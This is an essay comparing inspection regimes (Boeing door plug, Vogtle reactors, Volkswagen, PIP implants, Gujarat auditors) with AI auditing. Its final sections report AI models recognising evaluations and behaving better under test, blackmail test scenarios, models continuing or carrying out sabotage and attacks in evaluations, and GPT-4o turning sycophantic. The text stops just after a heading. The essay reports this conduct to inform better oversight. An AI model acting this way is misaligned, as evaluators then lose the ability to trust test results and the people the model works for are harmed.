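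The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of this type. Inspectors checked all of them except the accident aircraft and one they could not inspect because of sanctions, and every aircraft they checked had its bolts. That is good evidence that the design, as drawn, was sound. Still, a design can meet every rule and make a factory mistake easy to miss, and the NTSB recommended changing this one. Boeing and Spirit had developed extra catches that would hold the plug without bolts and would prevent workers from fitting the wall panel until the catches were engaged.

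Tests of the finished aircraft would not have helped much, since it flew normally for about three months. A pilot's routine walk around it would not have helped much either, because the gap was too slight to notice from the ground. The time to inspect the plug was the evening when someone closed it, but no inspector came because the record was missing.

An audit of the records can also miss work that nobody documented. After the accident, a search of Boeing's production system found 62 documented openings or removals of door plugs since 2018. All had removal records, but the search could not show whether any others went undocumented. The polio vaccine makers' reports had the same gap when they covered only the lots that passed.

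### The audits before and after

In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Boeing's Renton factory, 53 of them product audits, which follow particular parts or jobs. They listed 68 alleged violations. None cited the instruction on removing parts, although between 2018 and 2023 it was involved in 16 compliance problems that Boeing had reported or the FAA had found. The FAA accepted Boeing's correction each time. The instruction ran to more than 50 pages and described more cases in which workers did not need a record than cases in which they did. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years.

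The NTSB therefore partly blamed the FAA. The FAA's systems for planning audits and keeping records made it hard to see that the same fault kept coming back, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. According to CBS News, Jennifer Homendy, who led the NTSB, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. Her criticism seems fair, although only five inspectors were covering the whole 737 production programme.

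After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 MAX production. According to results the New York Times obtained in March 2024, Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit failed 7 of 13. The FAA counted 97 alleged violations at Boeing. A company can fail an audit because of a tool, a missing signature or an unclear instruction without the aircraft being unsafe, and the auditors did not choose their subjects at random, so Boeing's 37 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of how many aircraft had defects.

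In a rough comparison of the two rounds, the inspectors found alleged violations at a similar rate, about 0.9 per audit before the accident and about 1.1 afterwards. The number of audits the FAA did and how seriously it took the results changed more.

### Who issues the last certificate

The crashes and the plug led the FAA to take back some of the work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In December 2020, Congress also passed a law limiting delegation of critical design features. The FAA must now review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding that such a feature complies. This addresses the four-second assumption fairly directly.

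In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. In September it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787, alternating weeks with FAA staff. The FAA argued that this would let its inspectors spend more time watching the aircraft being assembled.

The door plug case supports this decision. The FAA was issuing all certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2023, so the regulator itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft before it left the factory. An independent inspector at the end of the line could not see behind a wall panel. An inspector on the factory floor has a better chance of finding such a defect, but only if someone reports that there is something to inspect. For MCAS, however, independence mattered a great deal, because the information was on paper and the people who held it had reasons to play it down.

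### Reviewing software while programmers write it

Airborne software has its own staged checks. The main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a way of meeting its rules. It sorts software into five levels according to the harm a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where the effects are minor.

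FAA guidance describes four reviews, which its own specialists or delegated engineers may carry out:

1. At the planning review, they read the developer's plans and coding standards before much code exists.
2. At the development review, usually when about half of the requirements, design and code are ready, they follow a sample of requirements down to individual lines of code, and trace code back up to find any that no requirement explains.
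3. At the verification review, again about halfway through the work, they examine test cases and results and ask which parts of the code the tests never exercised.
4. At the final review, they confirm that the developer has dealt with open problems and that the version for installation is the one that the evidence describes.

Reviewers come halfway through a stage so that a misunderstanding about, for example, how to write requirements affects only half of them. This method depends on reviewers being able to read how each requirement leads to the code, which they can't do with machine-learned functions.

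### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

All this reading is needed because no feasible test can show that a program meets the usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner, which is less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

The rule of three from the vaccine tests applies here, but it counts hours of testing instead of children. If software fails at a constant average rate, testers need about 3/*λ* hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than *λ* per hour.

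| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The test conditions would also have to resemble real flights, including the rare ones that cause trouble. If a failure occurred and programmers fixed it, they would have a new program and would have to restart the count unless they could prove that the repair did no harm.

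In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, but this also takes far too much testing when the target is so low. Another is to have separate teams write the same program and use the versions to check one another. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if even one failure in a thousand is common to both, the rate rises to about once in 100 million hours, ten times the target. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Proving that the overlap is small enough would take about as much testing as before.

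Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, came at the problem from the side of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take an observer who starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours works out at

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

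When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half, so ten thousand hours without a failure justify only even odds that the next ten thousand will also be failure-free. For a one-hour flight the chance of failure is about 1/*t*, so demonstrating a risk of one in a billion again takes about a billion hours. An observer could conclude that the risk is that low after less testing only if other evidence had nearly convinced them before the test began.

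### What a good process is evidence of

Much of the evidence for flight software comes from the plans, reviews and traced requirements of the development process. Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice very likely reduces the number of mistakes, but that nobody had the data to convert a list of practices into a failure rate. DO-178C does not assign failure rates to its levels. An auditor can confirm that a developer met all 71 objectives without knowing whether the software will fail once in a billion hours or once in ten million.

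Supporters of the standard can point to decades of airline service in which coding errors have very rarely caused a fatal crash. That is real evidence, but it comes only after aircraft enter service, and it covers well under a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years without a failure to support a rate of one failure per 10 million hours, and a thousand years to support one per billion. The record also comes from past programs, whose developers may have been more careful than the next team or had easier problems.

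The probabilities that manufacturers do calculate, mostly for hardware, also need scrutiny. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure was no more likely than one in 10 million. It multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this factor came from guidance for choosing test flights and was not a standard way to show that a system was safe.

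MCAS also shows what stage reviews of software can miss. When it received a false angle-of-attack reading, the software moved the stabiliser as specified, so a reviewer comparing the code with the specification could have found nothing wrong. But the specification conflicted with a broader Boeing requirement that MCAS must not interfere with recovery from a dive. The mistake was in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, where reviewers relied on documents that described a weaker version of MCAS.

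## The Vogtle reactors: inspections that work must wait for

A wall panel covered the door plug on the Alaska Airlines aircraft before anyone checked its bolts. Builders of nuclear plants hide far more of their work when they pour concrete over steel, seal pipes and cover cable trays, so an inspector who comes at the end can't see much of it. Nuclear quality rules therefore require builders to pause at some steps until someone has inspected the work. Two reactors in Georgia, Vogtle Units 3 and 4, show the benefits and drawbacks of these pauses. Southern Nuclear, which runs the plant, received licences for both in February 2012, and Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023.

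### Who may stop the work

The main US quality rules for building reactors are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*. The tenth of its 18 criteria covers inspection, and FindLaw's *Licensee and certificate holder inspection* gives a closely parallel rule for storing spent fuel. Under both rules, a hold point is a step that the owner's representative must witness or inspect, and work can't continue without that person's consent. The documents for the job must name each hold point, and the inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work.

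A witness point, a term from industry practice, is weaker. The builder tells the inspector when a step will happen and goes ahead even if the inspector doesn't come.

Both kinds of point go into an inspection and test plan, which lists the steps of a job in order and gives each party its part. An invented plan for one run of safety cable might look like this:

| Step | Maker (contractor) | Buyer (plant owner) | Regulator |
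|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the cable tray and its supports | Inspects and signs | Witness point | Reads the records |
| Lay the cables and measure the gaps | Inspects and signs | Hold point, before the covers go on | Witness point |
| Test the insulation and connections | Tests and signs | Witness point | Reads the records |
| Hand over the finished system | Compiles the file | Hold point | Reads a sample of files |

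The buyer's first hold point comes just before the covers go on, because after that nobody can measure the gaps without removing the covers. Too many hold points leave crews idle, but with too few, later work can hide faults before anyone finds them.

Under the US rule, work can continue past a hold point only with the consent of the owner's representative, not the government. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, watched a sample of the work at Vogtle, but crews did not generally wait for them, so their visits worked much like witness points. *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*, an internal NRC review (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024), describes how the construction schedule kept shifting, so that inspectors could no longer observe some steps they had planned to see. An inspector who misses a concrete pour can't watch it again, whereas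 an auditor of an AI model may be able to re-run part of its training. The NRC did have its own hold point at the end, because Southern Nuclear could not load fuel until the NRC had formally found that the plant met the criteria in its licence.

### The list in the licence

Under the older US procedure, an owner needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, so a finished plant could sit idle waiting for the second. Vogtle's combined licences covered both. In exchange, each contained a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC. By law, the list had to be necessary and sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the owner had built the plant, and would run it, according to the licence and the regulations. Each item consists of a design commitment, the checks the owner will carry out, and the result that counts as success.

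Unit 3's licence began with 875 items, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*. Of these, 819 came from the reactor's standard design, the Westinghouse AP1000, and 56 were specific to the site. Licence amendments later merged or deleted many, leaving 398.

Item 801 concerned the separation of electrical cables. The reactor's safety systems draw on four electrical divisions so that if one fails, the others can still work. A single accident could damage several divisions at once if their cables ran too close together, so builders must keep each division's cables apart from the others and from ordinary cables. To satisfy the separation items, Southern Nuclear planned to walk through every room of the containment and auxiliary buildings and check the finished cable routes. In June 2022, NRC inspectors found that the cabling for four valves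 broke a rule requiring a one-inch gap. They rated the fault as having very low safety significance, but the NRC would not accept an item as complete while a finding against it remained open.

To close an item, the owner sent the NRC a signed notice that repeated the item word for word, described the checks and explained why the results met the criterion. NRC staff read every notice and confirmed that the owner had reported every required check, that the reported result matched the criterion and that NRC inspectors had finished any inspections planned for the item. They did not check at this stage whether the work had happened as described, because that was the inspectors' job. If new information later undermined a closed item, the owner had to report it and show that the item still met its criterion, as happened with three items at Unit 3.

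On 29 July 2022, 38 days after the finding on item 801, Southern Nuclear reported that all 398 items were complete. The NRC made its formal finding on 3 August, and the company could then load fuel.

The NRC chose about 37 per cent of the items for direct inspection. For most of the list, its staff scored how much assurance they would gain by inspecting each item and picked those that scored at least 0.4. If they had picked at random, a single item that the company had wrongly declared complete would have had a 63 per cent chance of escaping inspection, while five such items would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of all escaping. A sample of this size is much better at exposing a builder who is often careless than at finding one bad item, although choosing items by score should have improved the odds of inspecting those that mattered most. The inspectors stationed at the site also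 read the company's internal fault reports every day, access that an outside evaluator working inside an AI company might have.

### Safety cables tied to ordinary ones

The four valves came late in a much larger problem. The NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), traces it to late 2019, when the project's own quality inspectors missed cables that were too close together. Staff knew about some of the faults but filed very few reports on them before November 2020, which hid a pattern, as happened with the vaccine lots that manufacturers threw away.

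The company's staff noticed the pattern first. In November and December 2020 they walked along the cable routes and filed 57 reports of inadequate separation. A wider search then found about 600 discrepancies in 64 rooms. The project's quality inspectors had approved 26 of the affected work packages without noticing anything wrong. Southern Nuclear issued a stop-work order in March 2021. After its own investigation, the company blamed a culture in which workers didn't follow standards and managers didn't enforce them.

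NRC inspectors made the most worrying discovery on 20 April 2021, when they saw safety cables tied together with ordinary ones inside cabinets of switches for the reactor's coolant pumps. Southern Nuclear then checked all 16 cabinets that served the pumps or the reactor's emergency shutdown system and found separation faults in every one. The faults affected all four divisions, so disturbances in ordinary circuits could have interfered with the shutdown system despite its redundancy.

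The company's search had missed the cabinets because it concentrated on the separation items in the licence, and the NRC judged that the wiring in these cabinets did not affect any of those items. According to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*, Georgia Power, one of the plant's owners, replied that the violations were already in its programme for correcting faults before the special inspection began in June. The dates are consistent with this, but the cabinets were in that programme only because NRC inspectors had looked inside two of them in April.

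To repair the damage, Southern Nuclear inspected the two buildings room by room, putting up scaffolding and lifting the covers off cable trays. Workers fitted clamps and insulating tape to separate some cables. The company also retrained its electricians and quality inspectors. S&P Global (2021) reported in June that year that the corrections had taken thousands of hours and that the schedule had slipped by several months. The NRC rated two of its findings "white", meaning low to moderate safety significance, and closed them after a follow-up inspection in March 2022.

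Running the finished plant would almost certainly not have exposed the fault. Two cables that are tied together carry power and signals just as well as two that are an inch apart. The difference appears only when something else goes wrong, such as an arc in the ordinary cable, and nobody would deliberately start arcs inside a new reactor's shutdown cabinets as a test. The NRC's report mentions a similar case at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, where a separation fault from the original construction was found in 2015. The newest reactor there had entered service in 1997.

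However, the company found most of the faults by looking at cables already installed, and the licence required a final walk through the finished rooms anyway. That walk would probably have caught many of the faults in the cable trays, though workers would then have had more finished work to take apart. It would have been less likely to catch the faults in the cabinets, which were outside the list and behind closed doors.

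The inspectors also cited loose bolts and badly fitted supports along the cable routes, but Southern Nuclear's analysis showed that the equipment would still have worked because the design was stronger than it needed to be.

### What the inspections cost

*Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, a presentation by Roberts, Southern Nuclear's manager for the list, reports that NRC inspectors had spent 143,000 hours on the two units by the middle of 2022, including travel and paperwork. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about seven people working full time for ten years. The company pays for this time by the hour, and even at $300 an hour the bill would be about $43 million, or a little over 0.1 per cent of the $32 billion to $34 billion that Industrial Info Resources gives as a 2022 estimate for the two units. Direct inspection of listed items took 29 per cent more hours than planned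 at Unit 3 but 32 per cent fewer at Unit 4, because crews had less work to redo and inspectors had learned from the first reactor.

These figures leave out the company's own effort, some of which went into disputes over wording. Each item was a legal requirement, so small departures needed formal treatment. One item required a protective coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. When a batch came out at 99.88, Southern Nuclear had to write an analysis justifying its use, which the NRC then had to review. Another item specified nitrogen for a test in which compressed air would have worked equally well, so the company had to apply for a licence amendment and an exemption before it could use air. More careful drafting would have avoided both episodes without reducing safety.

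The list also influenced where inspectors looked. They had to see particular items the NRC had selected in advance, and Nist and Lopez-Santiago write that "chasing" them wasted time whenever the schedule moved. Until the NRC relaxed its rules, inspectors also had to cover at least one item in every group of similar items, however small the risk.

At Unit 3 the NRC made 121 findings, 64 of them on listed items. All 64 were of very low significance. The only two that the NRC rated higher, both about the electrical work, were among the other 57. Two cases can't establish much, and the list may have made the builders more careful about the items on it. But Southern Nuclear's failure to look inside the cabinets is direct evidence that a list can narrow a search. The most important faults may be ones that nobody thought to list when the licence was drafted.

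Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that inspectors of future plants sample safety-related work as it happens instead of following a preselected set of items. That would make inspections harder for a builder to predict and easier to fit around a changing schedule. A fixed list of acceptance criteria is still useful because the builder knows in advance what it must prove before it can load fuel. The NRC could keep that list and give its inspectors more freedom to choose which work they inspect.

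### How much of the delay was inspection?

The same review concludes that the NRC did not unnecessarily delay construction. The agency was judging its own work, and one of its main pieces of evidence was the short wait between Southern Nuclear's last notice and permission to load fuel, which was five days for Unit 3 and eight for Unit 4. This measure excludes the work on amendments and paperwork over the previous decade. But the company would have had good reason to complain if inspectors had held up its crews, and in its presentation it complained mainly about redundant items, minor licence changes and unnecessary analysis.

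The months spent on the cables were mostly the result of bad installation. Inspection determined when the company did the work, which was much cheaper before the reactor had run than afterwards, when parts of the plant would have been radioactive.

Those months also explain little of the total delay. Georgia Power had first planned to open Unit 3 in 2016, so the reactor was about seven years late. Westinghouse, the reactor's designer and a main contractor, went bankrupt in 2017, and the project had to change its construction management. The pandemic followed. The bankruptcy also led to more inspection, because the NRC had to check the quality programme again under the new contractors. Nobody can divide the seven years neatly among these causes, because a badly run project falls behind and also gives its inspectors more to find. But after the NRC allowed Southern Nuclear to load fuel at Unit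 3, the company still needed almost a year of repairs and start-up tests before the reactor entered commercial service.

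## Diesel cars and breast implants: makers who deceived the inspector

At Vogtle, the company's own staff found and reported most of the cable faults. Inspectors depend heavily on such help, but some makers deceive them instead. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while an outside auditor certified PIP's quality system. Both companies underwent the checks but arranged for them to find nothing.

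### Software that recognised a test

Regulators use a laboratory test to approve a car's emissions. The car stands on rollers, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Because the schedule is fixed, results can be compared between cars, but the maker also knows exactly what the car will have to do.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them through Californian cities, along motorways and over hills. All three cars had US approval, and none showed a fault code. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. Their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, compare with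 the legal limit as follows:

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | A little over a third of the limit |
| Third car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills | Not tested |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. A cold engine can't explain the difference, because cold starts usually raise emissions and the road tests began with warm engines. The third car's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving. They also showed that one very bad result on a steep road doesn't prove cheating.

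The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues suspected that part of the first car's excess emissions came from the exhaust filter cleaning itself. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the software only when US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The next approval therefore worked as a hold point, which gave Volkswagen a strong reason to disclose the cause.

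Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, when emissions reached up to 40 times the standard, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software recognised the test from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

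Volkswagen designed the fault into the cars, so inspecting the production line would not have revealed it. Anyone inside the company who could read the engine software could have found it, and outsiders could find it by measuring the exhaust on an ordinary road. Repeating the laboratory test would only have made regulators more confident in a false result. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the agency told manufacturers it was adding tests to look for such software.

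### Europe moves the test onto the road

European regulators knew before the scandal that approved diesels polluted more on the road than in approval tests. ICCT (2014), a study by the research group that had commissioned the American tests, combined data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Nearly all the suppliers of its European data belonged to a working group that was preparing to add road tests to type approval.

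A maker can exploit a fixed test without illegal software by tuning the engine for the speeds and temperatures in the test and neglecting the rest. The gap between test and road emissions was not limited to one company. According to ICCT's summary of a 2017 study of 11 large markets, laboratory-approved light diesel vehicles emitted on average 2.3 times the limit in real use. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, describing the same study, attributes an estimated 11,400 deaths in the EU to the excess emissions of all diesel vehicles, including lorries.

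From September 2017, new types of car in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. At first they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, but regulators later reduced this allowance. Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has required member states to test cars already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations a year, in addition to checking that factories keep building what the authorities approved. The European Commission can run its own tests and fine a maker up to €30,000 per car.

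Testing one car in 40,000 can be enough to catch deceptive software, because every car of a model carries the same program, though it would be far too few to find a missing bolt. But a country that registers two million cars a year has to test only 50, so it will leave many models unchecked in any given year. A maker could also tune an engine to the road test's limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, although those limits cover far more of normal driving than the old cycle did.

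### Silicone that the auditor never saw

PIP deceived its auditor about both its product and its paperwork. Under EU law at the time, a maker of implants could sell them across Europe after a notified body had approved its quality system. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff used the advance notice to remove the industrial silicone and the papers that mentioned it, and showed the auditors records of approved medical gel.

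French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

A laboratory could have found the wrong gel by chemically analysing a few finished implants. Even if just half of PIP's production had contained industrial silicone, a random sample of five implants would have missed it only about 3 per cent of the time. PIP's fault was common, unlike the live virus in Cutter's polio vaccine, but the auditor had no test that could detect it.

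Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. For instance, an auditor could have compared the amount of medical gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

German judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required of TÜV. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The Court said that the notified body's role was to protect patients, and left the question of compensation to national law. DW's *ECJ rules against woman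 given faulty breast implants* (2017) overstated the ruling by reporting that the Court had found TÜV not responsible.

Under the ruling, an auditor had to investigate once it had a warning, but it had no general duty to make the checks most likely to produce one. Others can raise the warning, as the surgeons did, but by then patients already have the implants.

The European Commission had recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes how the judgment cast doubt on this practice. But the Court was interpreting the old directive. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, has since May 2021 required notified bodies to visit without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or of material from production.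 On that schedule, a manufacturer whose fraud lasted as long as PIP's would receive about two surprise visits.

### Five openings for a dishonest maker

Volkswagen and PIP exploited weaknesses that are easy to run together, although each needs its own remedy.

| Weakness | What a dishonest maker can do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knows the test | Design the product to pass that test | Vary the test, and measure the product in use |
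| The maker chooses the specimen | Submit something better than it sells | Take specimens from shops, owners or the production line |
| The maker knows the date of the visit | Hide materials and prepare the staff | Arrive unannounced |
| The maker supplies the records | Keep a false set | Compare them with suppliers' and customers' records |
| The maker hires and pays the auditor | Replace a strict auditor with a lenient one | Have someone else assign and pay the auditor |

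Fixing one of these gaps can leave the others open. An auditor who arrives unannounced but reads only the maker's false records learns little. Varying the test would have exposed Volkswagen's software, but it would not have helped with an auditor who never tested an implant. AI auditing is still a long way from closing all five gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

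### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Neither scandal shows how much the auditor's pay matters, since both companies deceived people who might have been honest. The best evidence on pay comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories, most of them textile plants.

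Each factory had to hire a certified auditor to measure its pollution in three seasons. An audit firm could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But the factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

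The researchers left about half the factories under this system and changed four things for the rest:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid accurate auditors more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

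To learn how honest the ordinary audits were, they also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without telling those auditors that they might. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings.

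Across all pollutants, 44 per cent of the repeat readings were over the limit. False passes made up 29 per cent of all the auditors' readings, so the auditors hid about two in every three violations. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80 per cent.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the central fund paid them. Their skill and equipment were the same, so the difference must have come largely from the incentives. Particle readings under the new system still clustered below the limit more than the repeat measurements did.

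Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits than at the others. The dirtiest factories had improved the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. A factory can top up a fixed fee with a bribe unless somebody rechecks the readings, and rechecking deters less if a lenient reputation still brings in clients. Rechecking a fifth of the visits is still a fairly strong check by itself, because if an auditor fakes ten visits, there is an 89 per cent chance that the engineers will repeat at least one of them.

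More frequent inspection did much less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report on the same project for the organisation that helped to fund it, gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from two to four a year. The regulator cited more factories for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any penalty.

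Gujarat's audit market was unusually bad, and the researchers warn against assuming the same effects in other industries or countries. But its central arrangement, in which a company hires and pays its own auditor, is common, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives for AI.

### When the same inspector comes back

An inspector may get used to a factory even if the company doesn't pay them. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) examined this in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, using US inspections of medical-device plants. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 product recalls at 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

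Inspection results predicted recalls only when the inspector was new to the plant. According to the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments, the risk of a recall was 31 per cent lower after a good result from a new inspector than after a poor one. Whatever the result, the risk was 21 per cent higher after the same inspector's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third.

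The researchers suspect that a plant relaxes its standards once its managers know the inspector. They estimate that never sending an inspector back to the same plant would prevent about 100 recalls a year and add $800,000 in travel costs, or $8,000 for each recall avoided. That is very cheap if familiarity causes the extra recalls. But regulators didn't assign these inspectors at random, and they might send the same person back to a plant because it has problems.

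Rotating inspectors also reduces the regulator's institutional memory, which was already limited at Boeing's factory. A new inspector would need a usable history of the plant, written by their predecessors.

### Models that notice a test

Evaluators often test an AI model by putting it in an invented situation, such as a set of company emails that gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Some models notice that the situation is artificial. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this model, which the AI developer Anthropic released in 2025, showed such awareness in its answers about 13 per cent of the time, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model had recognised all three scenarios used in those tests.

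A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so researchers look for signs in its internal activity. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes such awareness as significant and not always voiced. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models did.

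How far could this distort a result? Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *q* of cases and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise misbehaves at a rate *m*. The evaluator then measures (1 − *q*)*m*, and the rate without suspicion is

1/(1 − *q*)

times the measured one. At 29 per cent that is a factor of 1.4, tiny beside the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road results. But the calculation assumes that suspicion is spread evenly over the tests. In hugobowne's summary, the clear cases of voiced awareness came mainly from the most extreme scenarios and from those that looked designed as tests. If the model recognised 95 per cent of the blackmail scenarios, the factor for blackmail would be 20, and if it recognised all of them the test would reveal nothing about its behaviour elsewhere.

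When a model recognises a test, a pass stops being good evidence about ordinary use, as it did with Volkswagen's software. The causes can be very different, though. Someone at Volkswagen had to write the software and decide when it would switch on, whereas training can lead a model to behave better under test without anyone intending it. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of fake or suspicious content grew stronger during training. It suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent.

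Anthropic then tried suppressing those representations. Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing the tests therefore explained only part of the improvement in its scores. An auditor who searched the company's emails for a plan to deceive might find nothing, because there may not be one. The useful evidence is inside the model, and the developer has the best access to it.

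Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem has become. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

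The closest equivalent of a road test is an evaluation that resembles real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They used four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed case. This result carries more weight than a clean score on an obvious test because the models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use.

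Other results are harder to interpret. In later tests by UK AISI, evaluators gave models a piece of sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but the institute urged caution, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations. The same difficulty arose after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026. When UK AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

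## Chatbot faults of 2025: what counts as a batch of AI

Even a model that never detects a test can behave differently in use, because the developer may have changed the product since the test. Correct copies of a model's weights are identical, so an auditor learns nothing by sampling them like vials of vaccine. Behavior varies with how the developer trains each version and how it runs that version for users. In 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights and made the model sycophantic, while faults in how Anthropic ran its Claude models worsened their answers without any retraining.

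### An update that flattered its users

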